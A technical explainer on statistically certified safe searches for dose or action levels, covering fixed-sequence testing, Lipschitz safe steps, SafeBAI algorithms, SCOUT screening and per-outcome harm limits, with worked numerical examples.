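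The betting rule also stops early when a level is clearly safe. It typically certifies level 0.25 after about 10 trials and level 0.5 after about 45.

The threshold 1/δ is usually higher than it needs to be. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) therefore simulates many wealth histories assuming the tested hypothesis is true, and sets the threshold from their peaks. This makes the test more powerful but requires a way to simulate wealth histories under that hypothesis.

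### Testing upward until the first failure

Fixed-sequence testing lets the searcher test many levels without dividing δ. The searcher fixes the order of the levels in advance, starting with the most cautious, and tests each with the full error probability δ. They stop at the first failure and certify the levels that passed before it.

To prove this, let b be the lowest unsafe level on the grid. Since harm never decreases as the level rises, every other unsafe level lies above b, and the search cannot certify any of them without first certifying b. The test at b is wrong with probability at most δ, so the chance of certifying any unsafe level is also at most δ, however many levels the search covers.

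The method is valid for any order fixed before the data arrive, where b is the first unsafe level in that order. Monotone harm makes the upward order a good one because all the safe levels come before b. But a searcher who starts at the top and accepts the first level that passes gives every unsafe level a chance to pass, which is the 18% problem again.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, brought this method to machine learning. They look for settings of a trained model that keep its error rate below a limit. In one example, a model lists the objects in an image. Lowering its confidence threshold makes it list more objects, but more of them are wrong. For each threshold, they calculate a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if the error rate were above the limit. For the sub-Gaussian noise used here, a p-value is exp(−N·(γ − estimate)²/2σ²)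 when the estimate is below γ. It is at most δ exactly when the estimate plus w is at most γ.

The method suits software particularly well because every threshold can be tested on the same images. In a drug trial, each patient usually gets one dose, so each dose level needs its own batch of patients.

In the running example, with a grid step of 0.0625 and 100 trials per level, the search ends at level 0.5 about 86% of the time and at 0.5625 about 12% of the time. Level 0.5 passes in 97.5% of runs, compared with 87% if the searcher uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ among all 17 levels. Angelopoulos and colleagues also found large gains over Bonferroni in their experiments. They show that the error probability of fixed-sequence testing equals the chance that the first unsafe setting passes, which can be close to δ. The error probability with Bonferroni is typically much smaller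 than δ, so part of the allowed risk goes unused.

Other researchers have applied the upward search to different dials. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) increases the size of a set of recommendations until a test fails. *Calibrated Early Termination with Bounded Optimality Gaps for Constrained Vector Search* (2026) uses the upward search to decide how early a database search may stop. That paper chooses the order of its stopping rules on one set of data and tests them on another, so chance patterns in the test data cannot affect the order.

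The weak point of an upward search is that one early failure ends it. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes an example from a study of AI that suppresses alarms in intensive care. In 15 of 18 runs, the most cautious setting suppressed no alarms, so there were none to examine and the upper bound on its risk was 100%. An upward search would have failed at its first step in those runs. An earlier version of the system used such a search and certified nothing in any of 45 cases.

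One solution is to start the search at several points. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this is valid if each of J starting points uses an error probability of δ/J. With five starting points and 100 trials per level, the margin in the running example would rise from 0.030 to 0.035. If harm is monotone, starting points above a* waste their share of δ, but a failure at the lowest level no longer ends the whole search.

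### Adaptive versions

Fixed-sequence testing can also use the betting rule at each level. The proof still works because the wealth at level b reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. In the running example, certifying the nine levels from 0 to 0.5 takes about 140 trials on average, instead of the 900 needed with a batch of 100 at each level. Most of the reduction comes from the low levels, whose harm is far below the limit. The searcher still needs to cap the number of trials, since the wealth at a level near or above the limit may never reach 1/δ.

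Adaptive Learn-then-Test, which Matteo Zecchin and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps a separate wealth for every setting and works in rounds. In each round it chooses which settings to test based on the results so far, updates their wealth and checks which ones it can certify. It can drop a setting early if that setting looks unreliable. It stops when it has certified enough settings or run out of rounds.

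At any time, 1 divided by the highest wealth a setting has reached is a valid p-value, so the algorithm can pass these values to the Bonferroni correction or to fixed-sequence testing without losing the guarantee. Farzaneh and Simeone recommend the approach when each trial is expensive, such as when a robot's control policy must run on real hardware.

### Fixed and shrinking margins

A fixed margin is easy to use but is the right size for only one number of trials. With a margin of 0.05 in the running example, a level right at the limit passes 16% of the time after four trials, so the margin is too small. After 10,000 trials a false pass is practically impossible, but the rule still rejects every level much above 0.5, and more trials would not recover the lost 0.1.

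A margin proportional to 1/√N avoids both problems. Wang and colleagues use a shrinking margin to find the best of several drugs while giving only safe doses. In their basic model, harm is the dose times an unknown toxicity. In each round, the algorithm halves the margin and lowers the allowed error probability, which is proportional to 1/(round number)². With two drugs, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, round 5 has a margin of 1/32 and needs 218 trials per drug, while round 6 has a margin of 1/64 and needs 898. Halving the margin quadruples the number of trials, and the stricter error probability adds only about 3% more.

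After each round, the algorithm divides the harm limit by a cautious estimate of toxicity to set the next dose. To get the cautious estimate, it divides the margin by the current dose and adds the result to the toxicity estimate. Suppose the harm limit is 0.4, the true toxicity is 0.5 and the current dose is 0.2. If the estimates are exact, margins of 1/32, 1/64 and 1/128 over the next three rounds give doses of 0.61, 0.76 and 0.78, approaching the largest safe dose of 0.8. The dose rises quickly at first because a higher dose gives a more precise estimate of toxicity.

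A searcher who is unsure of the noise should choose a margin that is slightly too large, because the bound on the chance of a false certificate falls exponentially with the square of the margin, while the lost reward grows only in proportion to the margin. Using c times the correct margin changes the bound from δ to δ^(c²). With δ = 0.01, half the correct margin raises the bound to 32%. For normal noise, the actual chance at the limit rises from 0.12% to 6.5%. Twice the correct margin lowers the bound to one in 100 million, but with 100 trials it also lowers the highest level likely to pass from 0.48 to 0.42.

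### Errors that more trials do not remove

The half-width w covers only sampling error, which comes from chance variation in the readings. More trials at the same level reduce sampling error, but the margin needs a separate allowance for other errors.

Part of the margin comes from the gaps between tested levels, because certifying one level doesn't show that the levels just above it are safe. Staying at the certified level is safe and gives up at most one grid step. To go higher without testing, the searcher needs a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast harm can rise, and must increase the margin by L times the distance above the certified level. Suppose 100 trials at level 0.5 give an estimate of 0.35. Adding w gives 0.38, which leaves room for harm to rise by about 0.02. With L = 0.5, the searcher can go up to 0.54. If the searcher only knows that L is at most 1, the highest safe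 choice is 0.52.

Errors can also come from other estimated quantities, such as the noise level σ or the calibration of a gauge. If a gauge may read up to 0.01 too low or too high, the margin must grow by 0.01. In the running example, this lowers the action level by up to 0.04, however many trials the searcher runs with that gauge. The failure probabilities of the separate allowances add up, so δ must be divided among them.

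If every single outcome must stay within the limit, as Dragazis and Pacchiano require, the margin must also cover the noise in a single outcome. Bayesian drug trials instead limit the estimated probability that a dose is too toxic.

### A worked case: deciding which patients to test

*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) combines several of these corrections in a medical screening problem. Patients arrive one at a time, each with d measurements, such as temperature and blood oxygen. The hospital can pay for a test that reveals whether the patient is sick, or predict the answer without one. It wants to use as few tests as possible while keeping the share of wrong predictions among all patients below a target α. This must hold at every point in time, with probability at least 1 − δ.

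The model gives each patient a score between −1 and 1, which is a weighted sum of the measurements. A patient with score s is sick with probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)), so scores near zero are the hardest to predict. The hospital tests patients whose score is within a threshold τ of zero and uses the model's predictions for the rest. The dial is the degree of automation. Lowering τ automates more cases, which saves tests but causes more errors.

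If the hospital knew the weights and the mix of patients, it could calculate the lowest τ with an average error rate of at most α. In reality it has to estimate both. The algorithm, called SCOUT, calculates the threshold from its estimates but aims for an error rate below α. For patient number t, it subtracts four corrections from α:

| Correction | Source of error |
| --- | --- |
| √(log(2t²/δ′)/(2t)) | bad luck, since the actual share of errors can exceed the average |
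| √((2(d + 1)·log t + log(π²t²/δ′))/(4t)) | the unknown mix of patients |
| 2B/√λ | the estimated weights |
| 1/t² | gaps in the grid of weights and thresholds used in the proof |

Here δ′ is δ/7, because the proof adds up seven chances of failure. B is the radius of the confidence region for the weights and grows very slowly. λ measures how much the test results reveal about the combination of weights known least precisely, and grows in proportion to t. The algorithm then raises the resulting threshold by 3B/√λ + 1/t², partly because errors in the weights also affect each new patient's score.

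The hospital would need the correction for bad luck even if it knew everything else, because a policy whose average error rate is exactly α will often have an actual rate slightly above α. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this correction alone lowers the target to 0.065 after 10,000 patients and to 0.096 after a million. The correction allows an error probability of δ′/(2t²) at time t, and these shares again decrease fast enough to have a finite sum.

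Baharav and colleagues prove that SCOUT is safe by comparing it with an ideal policy that knows the weights and the patient mix. The ideal policy applies only the luck correction to the target. As long as SCOUT's estimates stay within their bounds, it tests every patient whom the ideal policy tests. When SCOUT makes a prediction, the ideal policy makes the same one, so SCOUT never makes an error that the ideal policy avoids.

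The price is extra testing. Compared with a policy that knows everything and only has to meet α on average, the number of extra tests over T patients is at most a constant plus a term of order

√(d·T·log(T/δ)/(p*·λ₀)),

where p* is the share of patients whom that policy tests and λ₀ measures how informative those tests are. Four times as many patients lead to roughly twice as many extra tests, so the extra share per patient roughly halves. The bound requires that patients arrive independently from an unchanging population, that p* is above zero and that no type of patient is extremely rare or extremely common.

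Most of the testing would be necessary anyway. Since scores lie between −1 and 1, even the most predictable patient has a 27% chance of a wrong prediction. An error target of 0.1 therefore requires testing at least 63% of patients on average.

The constants in the proof are also very large. With two measurements and a target of 0.1, the correction for the estimated weights alone exceeds 0.1 for at least the first 10 million patients, so SCOUT would have to test all of them. In simulations with a simplified version of the algorithm, Baharav and colleagues found that the error rate started far below the target α and rose towards it without exceeding it. The policy that had full information and aimed for exactly α often exceeded it.

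## How can a search avoid ever trying an unsafe level?

A search can avoid unsafe trials by starting at a level known to be safe and raising it in steps too small for harm to reach the limit. To choose such steps, the searcher needs a bound on how fast harm can rise. The upward test that stops at the first failure does not need this bound. It returns a safe level but may try an unsafe one along the way, because it stops only after a level fails.

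### Why the midpoint cannot be certified in advance

Before the first probe at 0.5 in the running example, the searcher knows that harm never falls as the level rises, that level 0 is safe and that level 1 is not. These facts fit both the true harm curve and a curve that stays at 0.1 up to level 0.01 and then jumps to 0.6. The searcher could not tell the two curves apart even with a million trials at level 0, because harm there is 0.1 on both. So the searcher cannot certify 0.5, or any other level above 0, without trying it.

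A Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast harm can rise, rules out the jump. Harm at 0.5 is at most 0.1 + 0.5L. If L = 0.5, this bound is 0.35, so the midpoint is certain to be safe. If L = 1, the bound is 0.6, so the midpoint might be unsafe, but every level up to 0.3 is still certain to be safe.

The search also needs a safe seed, a level already known to be safe, because without one the first choice could be unsafe, as *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) explains. In some models, other levels can also be shown to be safe before the first trial. Dragazis and Pacchiano, for example, use known bounds on their model's quantities to show this for some levels above 0.

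### The safe step

Suppose the searcher has tried level a often enough that the estimated harm ĝ is within w of the true harm. The next level is then

a′ = a + (γ − ĝ − w)/L.

The numerator is the room left below the limit after subtracting the margin. Dividing by L converts this room into a distance on the dial.

The definition of L gives g(a′) ≤ g(a) + L·(a′ − a). The chosen step makes L·(a′ − a) equal to γ − ĝ − w, so g(a′) ≤ γ + (g(a) − ĝ) − w. The estimate is at most w too low, which means g(a) − ĝ ≤ w, so g(a′) ≤ γ and a′ is safe. The same argument applies to each later step, so every level after the seed is safe as long as no estimate is more than w too low. An estimate that is too high only makes the step shorter.

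The proof does not use the assumption that harm is monotone. That assumption only adds that all levels below a′ are safe too. The highest certified level is always the best one to test, because a − g(a)/L never falls as a rises, so a test at a higher level allows the search to go at least as far as a test at a lower one.

In the running example, suppose the searcher knows only that L is at most 1, uses w = 0.025 and happens to get exact estimates:

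| Level tried | Harm | Room below the limit | Next level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| 0.275 | 0.2375 | 0.1625 | 0.4125 |
| 0.4125 | 0.306 | 0.094 | 0.481 |
| 0.481 | 0.341 | 0.059 | 0.516 |
| 0.516 | 0.358 | 0.042 | stop |

The search stops when the room falls below 2w = 0.05, because the margin would then take up more than half of it. Each step covers half the remaining distance to 0.55, the level where harm plus the margin equals the limit. If the searcher knew the true slope was 0.5, a single step would reach 0.55.

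With σ = 0.1 and a total failure probability of 0.01, of which each batch gets a smaller share than the one before, the five batches take 1,126 trials. The safe search ends at 0.516 without trying an unsafe level. Noisy bisection took about as many trials, 1,043, and found a higher safe level, 0.5625, but 698 of its trials were at unsafe levels. For the safe search to go higher, w must be smaller. Halving w to 0.0125 allows two more steps, to 0.560, but each batch then needs about four times as many trials.

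A fixed grid can stop the search before it reaches the largest safe level. With a grid step of 0.0625, the largest safe level on the grid is 0.5625, but the search would stop at 0.5 even with unlimited trials and w close to zero. The room at 0.5 is 0.05, and the next step could use up more than that if L were 1.

### Versions of the same rule

If the noise has a known maximum size E, one reading per level is enough, and E replaces w. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) builds a search on this rule and proves it safe by the same argument. The guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability. If the gauge in the running example were never wrong by more than 0.025, five readings would replace the 1,126 trials. The proof also works if a known increasing function of distance replaces L times the distance, which helps when harm can rise quickly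 at first and then more slowly.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) handles several harms with separate limits by giving each harm its own slope bound and noise bound. A setting must meet every limit, so on a single dial, the search takes the shortest of the steps that the harms allow. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) adds a rule that the confidence interval at a level may only shrink, so a certified level stays certified even if later readings there are more uncertain.

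*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to a policy with many adjustable parameters, trained on people's judgments of its behaviour. Each update uses at most half of the confirmed margin below the limits. The method also tries slightly altered policies to see which changes help, and the proof shows that these stay within the limits too. The guarantee holds for all T updates with probability at least 1 − Tδ.

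### What happens if L is wrong

If the searcher in the running example wrongly sets L to 0.25, the first step goes from 0 to 0.275/0.25 = 1.1, which is far above a* and past the end of the dial. Even stopping at level 1 would mean a harm of 0.6. More trials at level 0 would not prevent this, because the estimate there is already exact. Any L below about 0.46 takes the first step past level 0.6.

An L that is too high keeps the search safe but makes it slower. The search above takes 4 steps with L = 1, 9 with L = 2 and 23 with L = 5, and each step needs a new batch of trials. The search still ends close to the limit because it stops only when little room is left. A searcher who is unsure of L should choose a high value.

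A wrong safety constant can also make SafeOpt try unsafe settings. This safe search uses a statistical model to predict harm at untried settings, and it needs a bound on the complexity of the unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on one function with an allowed failure probability of 1%. No run tried an unsafe setting with the correct bound, but 1,338 runs did with a bound a quarter as large.

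### Where L can come from

The safest source for the bound is knowledge that doesn't depend on the search. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests physical knowledge of the system or detailed simulations, and leaves practitioners to judge in each case whether the resulting bound is reliable. For a robot, mechanics may limit how much stopping distance can grow with speed. Such knowledge is harder to get for a new drug, because patients may react in ways nobody has seen before.

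The searcher can estimate L from existing data. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a method based on extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values. The searcher draws many pairs of data points, calculates the slope between the points in each pair and records the largest slope. The searcher repeats this many times, then fits a distribution with a finite upper end to the recorded slopes and uses that upper end as the estimate of L. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) adds an allowance so that the estimate is at least as large as the true L with a chosen probability. Raising that probability makes the resulting plans more cautious.

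Other estimators can be unsafe because they can underestimate the constant. The rule in *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) uses the smallest constant consistent with the data, which approaches the true value as data accumulate but can be too low before then.

Estimating L during the search is circular because the trials used for the estimate would already have to be safe, so Fiedler and colleagues reject it for strict safety requirements. Trials at low levels may also give no information about higher ones. Suppose harm in the running example rose with slope 0.5 up to level 0.5 and with slope 3 above it. Trials below level 0.5 would then give an estimate of L = 0.5. With w = 0.025, the search would step from level 0.5 to 0.55, where harm would be 0.5.

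Not knowing L matters much less when unsafe trials are allowed. *Learning Thresholds with Latent Values and Censored Feedback* (2023) studies a search for the threshold with the highest average reward. With a known L, the bound on the number of trials grows in proportion to L. A version for unknown L adjusts the spacing of its grid during the search, and its bound grows only about as fast as the logarithm of L. A wrong guess about steepness in that problem requires extra trials but doesn't hurt anyone.

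### Why an upper bound requires crossing the limit

From safe trials, a searcher can estimate how far harm is below the limit, but not how far a* is above the levels tried. Suppose the searcher has tried levels up to 0.55, where harm is 0.375. Harm reaches the limit at 0.6 on the true curve, but on another possible curve it almost stops rising at 0.55 and reaches the limit only at 0.9. Both curves are monotone, satisfy L = 1 and agree at every level tried so far. To tell them apart, the searcher has to try higher levels, and on the true curve every level above 0.6 is unsafe.

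A searcher who only wants a good safe level can stop at 0.55. But Wang and colleagues want to identify the best of several drugs, the one with the highest reward at its own largest safe dose. To rule out a drug, they have to show that no safe dose of it could beat the best dose of another. This requires an upper bound on the drug's safe reward, which safe trials cannot provide if the only assumptions are monotone harm and a slope bound. On the second curve, for example, the drug could have a much higher reward at 0.9.

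A trial at a dose with harm above γ gives the missing upper bound on the reward of safe doses. Every safe dose is lower, and reward never falls as the dose rises, so no safe dose has a higher reward. Wang and colleagues therefore allow trials with harm up to γ + ε_safe, where the searcher chooses the allowance ε_safe. The goal is still to find the best reward with harm at most γ.

### How SafeBAI-Monotonic works

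Their algorithm for this problem, SafeBAI-Monotonic, assumes L = 1. This loses no generality if the searcher knows L, because measuring the level in different units can always make the steepest possible slope 1. The algorithm keeps a bracket for each drug, with a lower end that is safe and an upper end that it tries to prove unsafe. Both ends start at a known safe dose. The work proceeds in epochs, and the tolerance ε, which plays the role of w, starts at ½ and halves with each new epoch. An epoch has these parts:

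1. Raise the lower end with safe steps until the estimated room below γ is at most 2ε. Each step needs a new batch of trials.
2. If the upper end is not yet proven unsafe, raise it with the same kind of step, using γ + ε_safe as the limit. Stop early if its estimated harm minus ε is at least γ, which proves that the dose has reached or passed the limit.
3. If an earlier epoch has already proven the upper end unsafe, lower it by bisection. Try the midpoint of the bracket first. If the trials can't prove that it is unsafe, move halfway back towards the old upper end and try again. Give up and keep the old upper end once the two are within ε of each other.
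4. Drop any drug with a proven upper end whose estimated reward there, plus 2ε, is no higher than the best estimated reward at the lower end of any drug.

The algorithm halves its tolerance ε only when the room left before the safety limit is about as small as ε. Until then, a coarse estimate is enough to take a long step, and extra trials to refine it would be wasted. The algorithm stops when one drug is left.

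If one drug has the harm curve of the running example, ε_safe is 0.1 and the estimates are exact, the bracket does not move in the first two epochs because the tolerance is too large.

| Epoch | Tolerance | Lower end | Upper end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.413 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.400 | 0.609 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.503 | 0.673 (proven unsafe) |
| 6 | 0.015625 | 0.552 | 0.643 |

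In epoch 4, harm at the upper end is 0.405, slightly above the limit, but the tolerance is too large to prove it. In epoch 6, the bisection first tries 0.613, where harm is 0.406, and cannot prove that this level is unsafe either. It then moves up to 0.643 and proves that level unsafe.

With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, these six epochs take about 7,000 trials for this one drug, about three quarters of them in the last epoch. The highest harm during the search is 0.437, which is within the allowance but above the original limit.

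### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeBAI-Monotonic identifies the best drug and stops. An early version of the theorem adds that the algorithm uses "only safe arms", where an arm is an available choice, here a dose. This wording is easy to misread, because the algorithm cannot drop a drug until it has proven that one of the drug's doses is at or above the limit. The theorem in the version they published in 2022 states explicitly that every dose tried has a harm of at most γ + ε_safe.

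If harm must never exceed γ, the searcher can set the algorithm's limit to γ − ε_safe. Harm in the trials will then stay within γ, but the algorithm will compare the drugs at slightly lower doses and may choose a different drug as the best.

The number of trials is at most of order

log(1/δ) · Σᵢ Σₗ (nᵢₗ + mᵢₗ + l + 2)·4ˡ,

up to logarithmic factors. The sums run over the drugs other than the best one and over the epochs l until each is dropped. The numbers nᵢₗ and mᵢₗ bound the steps taken by the lower and upper ends, l bounds the bisection steps, and the 2 covers the repeat measurements at the start of an epoch. The factor 4ˡ is there because halving the tolerance quadruples the size of a batch.

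A simpler bound holds if harm rises with a slope of at least s near the limit. Let aᵢ be the dose at which drug i reaches the limit, and let Δᵢ be the difference between the best drug's highest safe reward and that of drug i. The main part of the bound is then

log(1/δ) · Σᵢ [1 + 1/s³ + (1 + 1/s)·aᵢ²/ε_safe²]/Δᵢ².

A second part grows with the distance from the starting doses to the region near the limit. The algorithm does not need s as an input. The proof also assumes that reward rises by at most 1 per unit of dose, because otherwise two nearby doses could have very different rewards.

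Most of this bound can come from the allowance, ε_safe. With s = 0.5, aᵢ = 0.6 and ε_safe = 0.1, the expression in square brackets is 117, of which 108 comes from the last term. Halving the allowance to 0.05 raises the expression to 441. A flat harm curve also slows the search, because the safe steps assume a slope of 1 and so are much shorter than necessary.

### Why the linear case needs no crossing

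If harm is the dose times an unknown toxicity, trials of safe doses also provide information about unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues' algorithm for this case, SafeBAI-Linear, is the shrinking-margin method from the discussion of safety margins. It uses a cautious estimate of toxicity to set the next dose. It also computes an optimistic estimate by dividing the margin by the current dose and subtracting the result from the toxicity estimate. Dividing the harm limit by the optimistic estimate gives an upper bound on the largest safe dose without anyone having to take a dose that high.

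For the earlier example, where the largest safe dose was 0.8, the doses and upper bounds are:

| Margin | Dose used for the trials | Next dose | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 1.16 |
| 1/64 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 1/128 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The upper bound falls from 1.16 to 0.82 although every trial takes place below 0.8. The straight-line assumption makes this possible. If toxicity rose faster at higher doses, steps based on that assumption could be unsafe.

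Wang and colleagues also prove how many trials the linear problem requires. Drug i has reward θᵢ and harm μᵢ per unit of dose, so rᵢ = θᵢ/μᵢ is its reward per unit of harm. The best drug has the highest such ratio, r*, and the gap is Δᵢ = γ·(r* − rᵢ). Allowing for normal noise of size σ, any method that picks the right drug with probability at least 1 − δ needs, on average, at least

(2σ²/3) · log(1/(2.4δ)) · Σᵢ (1 + r*² + rᵢ²)/Δᵢ²

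trials, with the sum over all drugs except the best. The proof changes one drug at a time so that it becomes the best, either by making it more effective or by making it less toxic. The searcher needs enough trials to rule out each of these changes. The 1 in the numerator is the cost of learning how effective a drug is, and the other two terms are the cost of learning where its safe range ends.

This lower bound holds even for a searcher who is told in advance which doses are safe. SafeBAI-Linear has to find the safe doses by testing, yet the main part of its upper bound is the same sum multiplied by log(d/δ), where d is the number of drugs, and by further logarithmic factors. Having to stay safe therefore adds little to the number of trials when the gaps are small.

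The remaining terms of the upper bound do not depend on the gaps, but they can be large. One grows as 1/γ⁸, which is about 1,500 for γ = 0.4 and 100 million for γ = 0.1. Another grows when the starting doses are very low, because harm is then small compared with the noise and the first estimates of toxicity are poor. If the highest available dose of a drug is safe, the bound has a further term that grows as that dose's harm approaches the limit, because the algorithm has to certify that the dose is safe.

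### The two experiments

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues tested SafeBAI-Linear with 5, 10 and 20 arms, each representing a drug. The limit was 1 and the noise variance was 0.5. The best arm had a highest safe reward of 1, the second-best 0.6 and all the others 0.2. For these values and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 50 trials with 10 arms and 90 with 20.

Wang and colleagues compared their algorithm, SafeBAI-Linear, with SafeOpt and with Safe-LTS, a safe method designed to keep regret low. All three always found the best arm without trying an unsafe dose. The number of trials grew roughly in proportion to the number of arms, and SafeBAI-Linear needed far fewer than the other two. They attribute this to SafeBAI-Linear's ability to drop a poor arm before finding its largest safe dose, while the other methods keep using trials on that dose.

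The second experiment compared SafeBAI-Monotonic with SafeOpt on 3, 5, 10 and 20 simulated drugs. Both toxicity and efficacy followed S-shaped logistic curves, which are common in dose-finding research. The toxicity limit was 0.3 and the noise variance was 0.1. Averaged over 20 runs, SafeBAI-Monotonic needed roughly half as many drug evaluations as SafeOpt for every number of drugs. It also ran faster, because SafeOpt's statistical model becomes slow after about 5,000 samples.

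The drugs in this test were easy to tell apart because the best one had an efficacy of about 0.5 at every dose, while the others stayed close to zero throughout their safe range. However, the slope bound used to set the steps was at least four times too high, since the toxicity curve never rises faster than 0.25 per unit of dose.

Wang and colleagues also changed both methods for the comparison. SafeOpt has no rule for deciding when it has found the best drug, so they added one. To simplify the runs, they gave SafeOpt a fixed margin constant and used the same confidence level for every batch in SafeBAI-Monotonic, whose proof requires a stricter level for each new batch. As a result, neither algorithm ran with the margins its safety proof requires. Wang and colleagues report that no run tried an unsafe arm, but for SafeBAI-Monotonic this must count arms within the allowance above the limit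 as safe, since the algorithm needs that allowance before it can drop any drug.

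## Is it enough to keep average harm below the limit?

Keeping average harm below the limit is enough when only totals matter, but not when a single bad outcome can injure someone. The safe searches described so far guard against errors in estimating average harm. With a perfect estimate, they would settle on the action level where average harm equals the limit. If the noise is symmetric, half of the outcomes at that level would exceed the limit.

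Skewed noise changes how often harm exceeds the limit but does not remove the problem. *Risk-Aware Continuous Control with Neural Contextual Bandits* (Ayala-Romero, Garcia-Saavedra and Costa-Perez, 2023) measured the problem on an experimental 5G network. The dial there divides signal processing between energy-saving processors and faster accelerators, and harm occurs when data miss their deadline. At one fixed setting, a rule based only on average reliability would have missed the reliability target with probability 0.35.

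### Noise that grows with the level

The running example has the same amount of noise at every level, but in many applications the noise grows with the level. *Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors*, a review of a group of cancer drugs, explains why this happens with drugs. A patient's exposure equals the dose divided by clearance, which measures how fast the body removes the drug. Exposure at a given dose typically varies by 50–100% between patients, and doctors cannot predict an individual's clearance. Doubling the dose doubles everyone's exposure, so it also doubles the differences between patients.

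*Phase I clinical trial of NH130 and the prediction of its pharmacokinetics*, a trial in healthy volunteers, shows the effect. Average exposure rose from 23 units at 6 mg to 364 at 90 mg, and the spread between people rose from about 6 units to about 128. The pattern is rough because each dose was given to only eight people. The spread was 27% of the average at 6 mg, 69% at 40 mg and 35% at 90 mg.

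Muscle force also varies more when the nervous system drives the muscle harder, but Nagamori, Laine and colleagues (2021) argue in *Force variability is mostly not motor noise* that noise in the muscles themselves explains little of this variability.

### A limit on each outcome

Dragazis and Pacchiano build this kind of noise into their model. In each round, the searcher sees a context x, which is a list of d measurements such as a patient's test results, and chooses a level a between 0 and 1. The outcomes are

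reward = s(a)·(r(x) + noise) and harm = s(a)·(c(x) + noise).

The response curve s (g in the paper) is known and rises from 0 at level 0 to 1 at level 1. The functions r(x) and c(x) are the average reward and harm at full level. In the main version of the model, each is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the searcher has to learn the weights. The noise is sub-Gaussian, with parameter σ for harm.

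The goal is to keep each single outcome at or below γ with probability at least 1 − δ. An outcome exceeds γ only if the noise exceeds γ/s(a) − c(x). The one-sided margin for a single reading is σ·√(2·log(1/δ)), so the level is safe if γ/s(a) − c(x) is at least that large, or equivalently if

s(a)·(c(x) + σ·√(2·log(1/δ))) ≤ γ.

More trials do not shrink this margin, because they improve the estimate of the average but do not make the next outcome less variable.

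Suppose the response curve is a straight line, s(a) = a, average harm at full level is 0.5, σ is 0.1, γ is 0.4 and δ is 0.05. The average-harm rule allows 0.4/0.5 = 0.80. The outcome rule adds a margin of 0.245 to the 0.5 and allows 0.4/0.745, or about 0.54. If the noise is exactly normal, these levels have the following effects:

| Rule | Highest level | Average harm | Outcomes above the limit |
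| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average harm at most 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Exact 95% rule for normal noise | 0.60 | 0.30 | 5% |
| Outcome rule for any sub-Gaussian noise | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.7% |

The drop from 0.80 to 0.54 is partly due to not knowing the shape of the noise. A searcher who knew the noise was normal could go up to 0.60.

In this model, lowering the level reduces both the average harm and the spread around it. If the noise stayed at 0.1 at every level, the outcome rule would allow a level of only 0.31.

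### How High-Probability Constrained UCB works

Dragazis and Pacchiano's algorithm is called High-Probability Constrained UCB, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound. It learns the weights while it chooses levels. Each round has these steps:

1. Divide every past reading by s(a) for the level that produced it. The result is a reading of r(x) or c(x) whose noise has the same size at every level. Leave out rounds at level 0, which carry no information.
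2. Estimate the weights for reward and harm by least squares, with a small penalty on large weights. Build a confidence region around each estimate.
3. For the new context, calculate the highest average reward and the highest average harm that the regions allow.
4. Put this pessimistic harm in place of c(x) in the outcome rule and find the largest level that satisfies it.
5. Choose that level if the optimistic reward is positive, and level 0 if it is negative.

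The algorithm estimates reward optimistically so that it tries treatments that might work, and it revises those estimates if the results are poor. It estimates harm pessimistically because optimistic estimates would expose patients to unsafe doses.

In the example, suppose there is one measurement, always equal to 1, and the searcher knows only that average harm at full level is at most 1. With a 1% allowance for estimation errors and readings that average out exactly, the level rises as follows:

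| Trials so far | Pessimistic harm at full level | Next level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.321 |
| 100 | 0.625 | 0.460 |
| 1,000 | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| 10,000 | 0.514 | 0.527 |

The level approaches 0.537 and never gets near 0.80, however many trials the searcher runs.

The division in step 1 also makes a trial at a low level as informative as one at a high level, so the searcher never has to accept more risk to learn faster. In Wang and colleagues' linear drug model, by contrast, the noise stays constant, so low doses give poor estimates of toxicity.

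The algorithm can run without being given a safe level only because the model already implies that level 0 and, in the example, every level up to 0.321 are safe. In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) limit average harm in every round without assuming a harmless zero level, and they call a known safe action "absolutely necessary".

### Two ways to fail

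An outcome can exceed the limit because the noise in that round was unusually large, with probability at most δ, or because the estimated weights were wrong, with probability at most δ′.

Noise can push the outcome above the limit in any round, so δ applies to each round separately. The probability δ′ applies to the whole run because it bounds the chance that the confidence regions fail in at least one round. In any single round, the chance of an outcome above the limit is at most δ + δ′, or 6% in the example.

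### The regret bound and its benchmark

Dragazis and Pacchiano prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ′, the regret over T rounds is at most of order

(1 + B/γ)·d·√T,

up to logarithmic factors, where B is the known bound on average reward and harm at full level. Four times as many rounds lead to about twice the total regret, so the loss per round halves. No algorithm can improve on the growth with d and T for linear problems in general.

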